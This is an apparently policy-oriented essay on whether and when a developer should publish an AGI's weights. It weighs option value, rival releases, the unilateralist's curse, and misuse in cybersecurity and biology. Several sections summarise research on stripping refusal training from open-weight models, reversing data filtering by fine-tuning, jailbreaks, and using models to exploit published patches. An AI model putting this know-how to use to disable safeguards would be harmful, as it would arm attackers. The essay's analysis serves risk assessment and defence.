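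Some arrangements have effects that their label doesn't suggest. For example, a developer may let only approved people download the weights. The public would regard such a model as closed, but an approved researcher could do almost anything with it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, recommend this arrangement for models that are too risky for open release but clearly useful to science. They compare it to the UK Biobank, which gives trusted researchers access to sensitive medical data. Solaiman considers the restriction unreliable because researchers share files and passwords within their circles, but she grants that it still creates a barrier.

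A licence adds little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes despite terms that forbade it. They describe methods for locking the weights with a secret key as early-stage and demanding. If a system is dangerous enough to need gating, a board would do better to treat gated downloads as an open-weight release with a delay of unknown length. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with the model on controlled machines and never receive the weights. This is much closer to trusted access and may allow a good deal of the same research.

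A service that sells fine-tuning raises the opposite difficulty, because the customer alters the model but never holds it. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example and count such services as closed. This seems right, since the developer can reject the training data, test the altered model before anyone uses it and delete it later. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safety training of a hosted model as well as a downloaded one, but the filters around the hosted service stay in place. An open-weight release lets users both alter a model and escape its developer's control, while a fine-tuning service lets them only alter it.

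Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets everything an open-weight release would have provided, even though the company's policy has not changed. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Theft is worse than release in one respect, because outside researchers and defenders get no copy to study, and they and the developer may not know that a copy is circulating. The options in the table from a public service down to a stored shutdown all assume that the weights are secure, so a developer that cannot protect them against a hostile state has less control over who uses its system than it has announced.

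A developer can also withhold the weights but publish the methods. OpenAI did this with the larger versions of GPT-2, publishing a paper on the model in February 2019. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich planned to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In November, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the full model could no longer keep it from motivated people, because OpenAI had already described it. Replicating a leading model now costs far more, so published methods would mainly help rich companies and governments. Those recipients matter most to a board worried about a rival state, and the board can't take back methods or weights once they are published.

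### Weights, methods, use and oversight

"Open or closed" covers at least four decisions: who holds the weights, who knows how to build the system, who may use it and for what, and who checks on the people making those decisions. A developer can be open on some and closed on others. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of the largest GPT-2 model for months while its methods were public. A developer can also release the weights and keep the methods secret, or offer the same weights to different users on different terms. Anthropic said at launch that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is a public service, while Mythos 5 is offered through trusted access to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

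Oversight is the easiest of the four to overlook, because people tend to assume that openness provides it. Anyone can audit a published model and report its faults, but they cannot make other users install a correction. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in a popular open model can persist in many products built on it, since each downstream developer decides whether to update. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault everywhere at once, but outsiders may need its permission to find the fault. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could send the developer a program for examining the model's inner workings, which the developer would run before returning the results. The developer would not have to share the weights, but the researcher would have to trust it to run the program honestly.

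Shevlane also distinguishes between "democratising" AI by letting many people use it and by giving them a collective say in how it works and what it is for. Publishing the weights lets anyone with the hardware use the model, but each user can then ignore what the others decide. A closed developer that makes its own rules doesn't give people a collective say either, but it could keep the weights and let someone else set the terms of access. Shevlane proposes either government standards that bind every developer or a central repository that would host many developers' models, with an expert body to decide who may use which abilities and to monitor compliance.

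## Irreversible release and the value of waiting

Most of a board's options leave it free to change its mind. It can widen a trusted-access scheme and later narrow it, or keep a system in-house now and publish it next year. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that freedom because nobody can recall the copies. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and point out that many established safety procedures fail once the developer gives up control of the weights.

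This asymmetry is a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't determine how long a board should wait or how much it should give up by waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the same problem in the 1970s, when they asked how to value a natural area that a developer might destroy for good. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, explains their answer with a forest. The owner can clear the forest for farming now, or keep it for one period and then decide. Clearing it after the wait is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits to find out therefore gets 320 or 140, while one who has promised to preserve the forest forever gets 320 or 60.

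Quasi-option value is what the owner gains by postponing the decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and the owner can learn something in the meantime that reduces the uncertainty.

### A simple model of the choice

The same reasoning applies to a board with a finished system. Let *p* be the chance that open release proves harmful, *B* the benefit to society if it does not, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of waiting to find out, which is mainly the benefits that people go without. Assume that by the end of the wait the board knows for certain whether release is harmful, and publishes only if it is not. The two choices are then worth:

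- Releasing now: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- Waiting: (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*

With *B* = 100, *L* = 1,000, *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 20, releasing now is worth 95 − 50 = 45, and waiting is worth 95 − 20 = 75.

The benefit appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Waiting is better whenever *c*, the loss from waiting, is smaller than *pL*, the expected loss that waiting avoids. Here *pL* is 50, so the board should accept a loss of up to 50 to get the answer. If waiting loses 20, it is justified once the chance of harm exceeds 2%. A board that asked only whether release would do more good than harm on average would publish at any *p* below about 9%. At 5%, release would pass that test, but releasing immediately would still be worse than waiting by 30. Waiting leaves the board free to release later, and on these numbers it is better than never releasing the system as long as *p* is below 80%.

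A company that bears only part of the loss may release a system too early. Commey (2026) distinguishes what is best for society from what is best for a laboratory that counts only its own share of the harm, using a much fuller mathematical model of release in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* If the company in the example counts a tenth of *L*, releasing now is worth 90 to it and waiting is worth 75, so it will release the system even though waiting is better for society. A company that sells access may instead withhold the weights for too long, because doing so protects its subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

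Rivals weaken the case for waiting. Let *q* be the chance that one of them publishes an equivalent system during the wait. If that system is harmful, the harm happens even though the board waited, so waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *c* − *qpL*. In the example this comes to 75 − 50*q*, which equals the 45 from immediate release when *q* is 0.6. At higher values of *q*, the board does better to release at once, but even if a rival was certain to publish, waiting would leave the board only 20 worse off, which is the value of *c*.

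A longer wait gives rivals more time to release, which raises *q*. If a rival's release is equally likely on any day and takes a year on average, *q* is about 39% after six months and 63% after twelve. A board in that position could justify waiting six months but not twelve, even if the longer wait had no additional downside. How long a board can justify waiting therefore depends heavily on how far behind its rivals are.

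All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows *p* or *L* for an AGI, and if *L* includes the end of civilisation, the result depends almost entirely on a guess about a small probability. The model also leaves out imperfect learning, harm from the delay, and any lasting control the system's holder gains while everyone else waits.

### What a board can learn before publishing

Real tests miss some harmful systems. Suppose that testing catches a harmful system with probability *s* and never flags a harmless one, and that the board publishes if the tests find nothing. Waiting is then worth 25 + 50*s* when no rival is about to publish, so the tests must catch more than 40% of harmful systems to justify the delay. Waiting is still better than releasing at once if the only problem is that tests miss half of harmful systems, or if the only problem is a 30% chance that a rival publishes first.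 With both problems, waiting is worth 42.5, slightly less than releasing at once.

A board therefore needs to know where its information will come from. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes between learning that happens independently of a project and learning that only the project can provide. A company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat. If only acting provides the information, the case for some action is stronger, though how much action depends on how quickly it produces an answer.

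Economists have since had the same disagreement about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns about the risks over time, and concluded that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that some harms may appear only when people put AI to real use, in which case waiting also delays their discovery.

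Made-up numbers can illustrate Gans's argument. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 40% chance of being harmful, and does damage of 3 per period if it is. Full adoption in the first period then has an expected value of −0.2, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If people can abandon a harmful technology, the second period has an expected value of 0.6, so adopting is worth 0.4 overall. If they can't, the second period also has an expected value of −0.2, and adopting is worse than not adopting by 0.4.

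Opening a hosted service is reversible, unlike an open-weight release. Gans wrote about AI adoption in general, but for a board, his argument for moving quickly mostly supports opening a public hosted service, because the developer can observe how a great many people use the system and still withdraw it.

A developer that offers its model only as a service learns little about what people would do with a copy whose safeguards they had removed, because the service's users work behind the developer's filters. The developer can investigate some of this itself. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them as an attacker might and tested the results. It is much harder to simulate what thousands of independent programmers will build. The best evidence of that may come from publishing a weaker model first, as OpenAI did with the smallest GPT-2.

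Developers often don't wait before releasing weights. Commey collected the dates of five well-known releases, and three of them, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, came with their weights on the day they were announced. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights, which can't have been long enough to learn much about misuse. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the whole of GPT-2. Commey picked the five to show a range, so they don't establish what is typical.

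Waiting can also make the eventual release less harmful, an effect the simple model omits by holding *L* fixed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines a laboratory that gives a new AI model to the defenders of computer systems before anyone else, and weighs their gain against the losses from delaying the public release. Mozilla, for example, used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

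A developer could postpone its study period until it has a stronger model that can do more of the safety research. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), this is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date by then. Even if both conditions hold, postponing may not be worthwhile, because it leaves the hazards of the intervening period unaddressed.

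### The unilateralist's curse

One board's decision to wait can't preserve the option for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who can each take some step that affects all the others. Each of them means well and relies on a private estimate of whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, most of them may see this and hold back, but the step still goes ahead if one person misjudges it.

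If each of *N* developers has a chance *e* of wrongly releasing a harmful system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. If *e* is 10%, this is about 41% for five developers and 65% for ten. To bring the risk for five developers back down to 10%, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. The argument doesn't require anyone to be selfish or reckless. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, was the one who did, believing that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

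A board deciding whether to wait can set *q* in the earlier model to the chance that at least one rival makes a mistake. If each of four rivals has a 10% chance of making one, *q* is 34%. Waiting is then worth about 58, compared with 45 for releasing now, and it would take nine such rivals to make releasing now the better choice. The curse can therefore be serious for the world even when each developer has good reason to wait. But if boards expect the worst of each other, a board that believes *q* is above 60% will publish, which makes that belief true for the others.

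The 41% figure also assumes that the developers err independently. They read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes are probably correlated, which makes it less likely that at least one errs but more likely that they all do. Competition, however, probably raises each developer's chance of convincing itself to release.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become more reluctant to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also correct their own estimates by asking what they would believe if they learned they were the most optimistic member of the group. In one of the paper's examples, each of four people should act only if they estimate the step's value to be above zero by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates.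 *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, likewise argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. If sharing evidence and correcting estimates both fail, the members can defer to a vote or an existing institution while continuing to disagree with it.

Scientists have held back before, and on a larger scale than the Munich student who kept his GPT-2 replica private. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their work on recombinant DNA, and the moratorium held until they agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. AI developers are fewer than those microbiologists, but they have far more money at stake and work under rival governments.

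One objection is that progress often comes from people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones. They add that past societies may have been too deferential, which the curse happened to offset.

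Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that institutions often make it harmless. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since the later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as a case of all three. Open weights fit his description well, because no one can stop them at a later stage.

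The curse also works in reverse when several parties each hold a veto. If a release needs the approval of five bodies and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a beneficial release fails about 41% of the time. Adding approvals to guard against a rash developer therefore also blocks more good releases. A majority vote avoids both errors better than letting any single party release the system or letting any single party block it.

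### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may also be irreversible. Similarly, while a board keeps an AGI closed to study the risks, its company or the government that supervises it could build a lead in wealth or political influence that later publication would not undo.

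In the simple model, waiting was ahead by 30, so a 3% chance that the delay leads to a lasting loss of 1,000 would cancel the advantage. A 3% chance of an entrenched monopoly seems plausible for a system that outperforms people at most work, though whether such a monopoly would be as bad as the harm from release is a separate question.

Commey's model allows for lasting losses from both open release and control. The risks of control include political capture, a breach at the provider, and the failure of a service on which everyone depends. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of cases where the assumed losses from control were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% of cases where they were in the highest quarter. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities, but a comparison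 that counts only the permanence of open release clearly makes the closed options look better than they are.

The risk of entrenchment also depends on how a board chooses to wait. A company can keep the option to publish its AGI either by using the system secretly in-house or by selling access on equal terms. Secret use carries more of this risk because the company gains a private advantage every day, whereas selling access shares some of the gains and still lets the company withdraw the system.

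Keeping a system closed may also fail to preserve a usable option to open it later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when businesses should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that postponing a decision creates an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible losses and a real decision still to make. If a developer's revenue depends on keeping its weights private, its investors may never let it publish them, even though it technically could. The ability to open later is then worth very little to the public.

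### Deciding when the wait ends

A board can always ask for more information, so it can justify waiting indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but they leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Evidence about AI risk emerges slowly while the systems change quickly, so a board that insists on proof of safety may still be waiting when the model is obsolete.

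The arithmetic of waiting doesn't support this. With the test that catches half of harmful systems and no rival close behind, a first wait is worth 50, compared with 45 for releasing at once. If the test finds nothing, the chance of harm falls from 5% to about 2.6%. A second wait of the same kind would avoid an expected loss of about 13 but lose 20, so the board should publish. The board will therefore stop waiting at some point, as long as it treats a clean result as evidence of safety. If no result would persuade it to publish, it has already decided to refuse, and it should defend that decision openly instead of calling it a delay.

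In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) say in *Technology Speed Limits* that the call seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal. The absence of significant harm is only weak evidence that the risk was low in 2023. A gamble with a 5% chance of disaster turns out well 19 times in 20, so people who advised against it will usually look too cautious afterwards.

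Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that a regulator cap how far a technology may scale up in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence arrives, rather than impose a single long wait. They prove that, in their model, this gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about the harm. Such a cap suits a hosted service, which can admit more users or unlock more abilities month by month, better than open weights, which make the whole system available to everyone at once.

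People who find software flaws have long reported them privately to the maker and published them after 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension. Landolt and colleagues explain that this deadline is meant to allow enough time for a repair while pressing the maker to hurry. A fixed date would be riskier for an AGI, because nobody can undo the release if the protections aren't ready in time. Commey therefore ties early access for defenders to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems. Commey also lists events that should reopen the decision, including a new foreign release, a sharp fall in running costs, or a failure to deliver the promised protections.

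A board could set a date for deciding whether to release the system, rather than a date for releasing it. Before the wait begins, it would publish the tests it plans to run and the results that would lead it to open the system. On the decision date, it would have to publish the weights, refuse, or explain what it could still learn by waiting longer and what would be lost by the delay.

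## Misuse and the balance between attackers and defenders

The arithmetic of waiting treats the harm from an open release as a single number and doesn't ask what the harm would be. People who want powerful systems kept closed most often have misuse in mind. Their argument has four premises:

- The system would give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack.
- The safeguards against giving that help do not survive publication of the weights.
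- Some of the people who get the weights intend harm.
- Defenders cannot adapt fast enough to stop them.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has a strong reason to keep the system closed. But the evidence is much better for some premises than for others, and it differs between software and biology.

### How much help models give

In biology, the public evidence mostly shows that developers have been unable to rule out the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons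 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it made one of the most thorough public attempts to measure what an attacker could get from an open model. Developers had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but a board can learn little from that about a version someone has altered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept those versions private. They assumed an attacker who had real expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

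The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3. In cybersecurity the extra training made hardly any difference, and neither model could complete a single exercise on a simulated computer network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" threshold in either field. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

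Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Attackers can also try again with the same weights as methods for getting more out of them improve, so by 2027 they could exceed a worst case estimated in 2025.

The cybersecurity result was soon out of date. Most of the model's failures had come from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on a promising approach, rather than from ignorance of hacking. A year later, at least one open model had overcome these weaknesses. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.AI published in August 2026, can build complete attacks without human help. The paper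 comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but researchers at Epoch AI have since demonstrated such attacks themselves. The premise about serious help therefore now holds for cyberattacks. It remains unproven for biological attacks, where most tests use harmless stand-ins and a good answer on paper is far from successful laboratory work.

### What happens to safeguards after publication

A model released with open weights keeps its refusal training but not its outside filters and monitoring, and the refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got all 21 open-weight models they tested to comply with harmful requests while largely preserving the models' abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,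 2026) reports that people have already produced thousands of versions of open text models with the safeguards disabled.

An attacker can easily remove a model's refusals because refusal training leaves the knowledge from pre-training in place. The attacker doesn't have to teach the model any biology. If the developer filters out the dangerous text before training, the model lacks that knowledge, and an attacker has to supply the missing material and train the model on it.

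O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how much longer filtering training data lasts than safeguards added after training. They built several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge, using test questions as a proxy for real weapons expertise. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added to other models. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly broke those safeguards but had no effect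 on the filtered models.

This is still a low financial barrier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run takes about $50 of computing time, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may be harder than paying for the computing time.

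Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on models trained on protein sequences, a type of model that biologists usually share openly. They trained models of different sizes with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering therefore became more selective with size, which is encouraging. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance, for about $80 even with the largest model.

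Developers may be able to make it harder for attackers to restore dangerous knowledge that was kept out of a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and, at regular intervals during training, also pushed the model to get worse at predicting text from the unwanted field. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Undoing this in their largest model took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest. Even so, the attacker needed only 2.1 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the original training text. The largest model had about one billion weights, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in models a thousand times that size.

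Results also depend on the subject and on how thoroughly the developer filters. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological text in gpt-oss's training data, which had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering builds more durable safeguards when it covers a whole scientific field than when it targets a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of how software fails. A model without that knowledge would probably also be worse at programming.

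A model can also gain the missing knowledge without fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models did well. A model that can search the internet could find such passages itself, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's handling of dangerous material, stopped the models from using supplied passages in this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

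O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model probably adds little when an attacker can search for the material and read it directly. That is a fair reply for a model that merely repeats a passage, but a much weaker one for a system that can read hundreds of papers, combine them and correct its user's mistakes. Such a system might also work out the missing facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of their training data, and they consider it an open problem whether dangerous abilities can arise from text that would pass a filter.

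Once a board has declared its system AGI, it can filter dangerous material from the training data only if it is willing to train the system again. The technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) must also be applied during training. It confines dangerous knowledge to particular weights so that the developer can delete them later. Maiwald and colleagues observe that, unlike filtering, this could produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and one without the dangerous ability. If the developer had planned for this, the board could then consider publishing only the reduced model.

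Özcan and colleagues note that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Developers of closed models can at least block a jailbreak once they notice it.

### Who would do harm

Some people will misuse an open model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could bypass the restrictions on Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2.

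This establishes the premise for crime, but the worst scenarios require someone who wants to kill a great many people. Such people are far rarer than thieves, and they also need the means to do it. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The attacker in OpenAI's study has expert staff and a large budget, and so resembles a government programme or a rich criminal group more than a lone extremist.

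However, an extremist may not have to do the expensive work of removing a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that once one capable group has done it, that group can pass the altered model on to everyone else. Assessing only what each attacker could do alone will therefore understate the danger from the least skilled attackers.

### Software and the race to install repairs

In software, attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, but defenders have a large advantage because they can copy one repair to every user. Maintainers can also search a program before they release it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as serious, equal to almost a fifth of the serious ones it fixed in 2025. In April 2026, after Mozilla gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in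 the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's chosen partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview.

These successes are good evidence that AI helps defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing the weights, because they involved closed models and a developer that chose its partners. Publication gives more defenders access. Small teams and volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone relies on, and many of them will never be invited to a trusted-access scheme. With an open model, they can check their code while paying only for the computing power.

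Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches people's computers, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw, since anyone can compare the new code with the old. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. If the gap is ten days, an attacker who needs a month to turn the fix into a working attack is too late, but one who needs two days has eight days to attack. Defenders can prevent this only by delivering the fix within two days, or by keeping it secret until they can.

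In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and colleagues at Epoch AI tested how quickly an open model could exploit the gap between publishing a security fix and shipping it. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each took less than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing power, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page.

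The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments and building a realistic test environment, so a first attempt could cost an attacker much more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. Ament and colleagues showed that a determined person no longer needs rare expertise or a closed company's permission to exploit a patch gap, though they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. They presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

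Keeping a program's code secret gives only partial protection. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Epoch AI's researchers have not yet tested open models on closed-source software, but they expect the threat to grow.

AI finds more flaws for defenders to fix, but each fix they publish may show an attacker where to look. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow. Makers of hospital equipment and factory controllers often take far longer, and their customers may put off installing an update because it means stopping the machine.

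These slow defenders matter most when a board decides how long a head start to give. Z.AI announced a two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave selected security partners earlier access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A browser maker can ship two updates in that time, but a hospital may not have installed one. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI may favour attackers in the short term, which seems plausible for organisations that update slowly. In the longer term, defenders might gain the advantage by removing most of the flaws in important programs before release, but nobody has shown that they can remove flaws faster than new code adds them.

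### Why biology is different

Defenders can't update the human body as they can software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and that December Britain approved the first vaccine to have completed large trials. This was unusually fast, but by then the virus had spread around the world, and manufacturers still had to produce billions of doses. Other defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, take years to build and must be in place before an attack. Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in making society more resilient to biological threats, but a board can't assume that anyone will make that investment before the release date.

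Attackers face delays in biology as well. They need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a failed experiment can set them back weeks, whereas a hacker can try again in minutes. AI advice therefore removes a smaller share of the obstacles than it does in hacking. But if an attack with a contagious pathogen succeeds, the harm can spread without further effort from the attacker, and defenders cannot quickly distribute a fix.

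Software and biology thus call for different precautions. In software, developers are unlikely to be able to remove dangerous knowledge without damaging useful abilities, but defenders can act within days if they have early access and are ready to release fixes. In biology, defence is slow, but most uses of a general-purpose model don't require specialist knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Developers can therefore filter out that knowledge, or confine it to a model for vetted researchers, with little effect on most users.

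### The defenders' case for open weights

Trusted access is a compromise meant to give defenders the model while keeping it from attackers. Critics object that security work should not rely on a closed supplier. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders who run an open model on their own machines can respond faster and depend less on a few companies.

Running a model locally matters because a company investigating a break-in may have to examine customer records and passwords that it cannot send to an outside service. Being able to inspect the model lets defenders test the exact one attackers are using, including versions with the safeguards removed. Independence protects defenders from a supplier that raises its prices, closes their account or refuses a legitimate request. Filters interrupted Moonshot's coding tests, for example, even though the tests were harmless. Sometimes the supplier may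 also be the source of the attack. According to a news report on the site traeai, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used an earlier GLM model to strengthen its systems after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into them.

These are good reasons to want capable open models for cybersecurity, but they don't show that defenders need the most powerful one as soon as it is finished. Defenders can already run an older open model locally and independently. However, if attackers are using a stronger system, defenders with only an older one may miss flaws that the attackers find.

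The case for open release is weaker in biology than in software because the most dangerous biological knowledge has fewer legitimate users. Millions of people write and maintain software, and no company could vet them all. Far fewer work on vaccines against dangerous pathogens, and most of them belong to laboratories and public agencies that a developer can identify. Restricting access to trusted users would therefore exclude many more useful defenders in software than in biology.

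### What changes if the system is AGI

Many attacks don't happen today because the people who want to carry them out lack the skill. Suppose a million people obtain a system and one in 100,000 of them, or ten people, wants to cause mass casualties. If only 1% of such people have the ability, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.1. If the system raises that share to 30%, the expected number rises to 3, although nobody's intentions have changed. These numbers are invented, but a similar increase in ability could make past experience with weaker models a bad guide to the risk from stronger ones.

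Of Zhang's six attributes, an AGI would supply technical skill and knowledge of the field, and much of the organisation, since many copies could divide up a long project. It would not supply a laboratory, and it would supply money only if its user could use it profitably. This suggests that an AGI would help attackers sooner with cyberattacks, which need little besides skill and computing power, than with biological attacks.

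An AGI would also weaken the safeguards that now seem most durable. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers currently lack the ability to fine-tune a language model, but a system with a good engineer's skills could do that work for them once its refusals were removed, and removing refusals is relatively easy. Filtering the training data would also delay attackers for less time. DeepMind's definition of a general system includes the ability to learn new skills, and a system that can learn a subject by reading about it can learn one that its developer left out.

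The same abilities would help defenders. An AGI could search a program for flaws, write the repairs, check that they don't break anything and prepare the update, perhaps within hours. It could also design vaccines and interpret signs of an outbreak. It could do much less to hurry a clinical trial, build a factory or persuade a hospital to restart its machines for an update. Whether defenders keep up will increasingly depend on these slow steps as the system speeds up the rest of the work. Before publishing the weights, a board would therefore need to know how long the slowest defenders of essential services take to install a repair, and which protections against a pandemic already exist.

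## How much a restriction achieves when rivals are close behind

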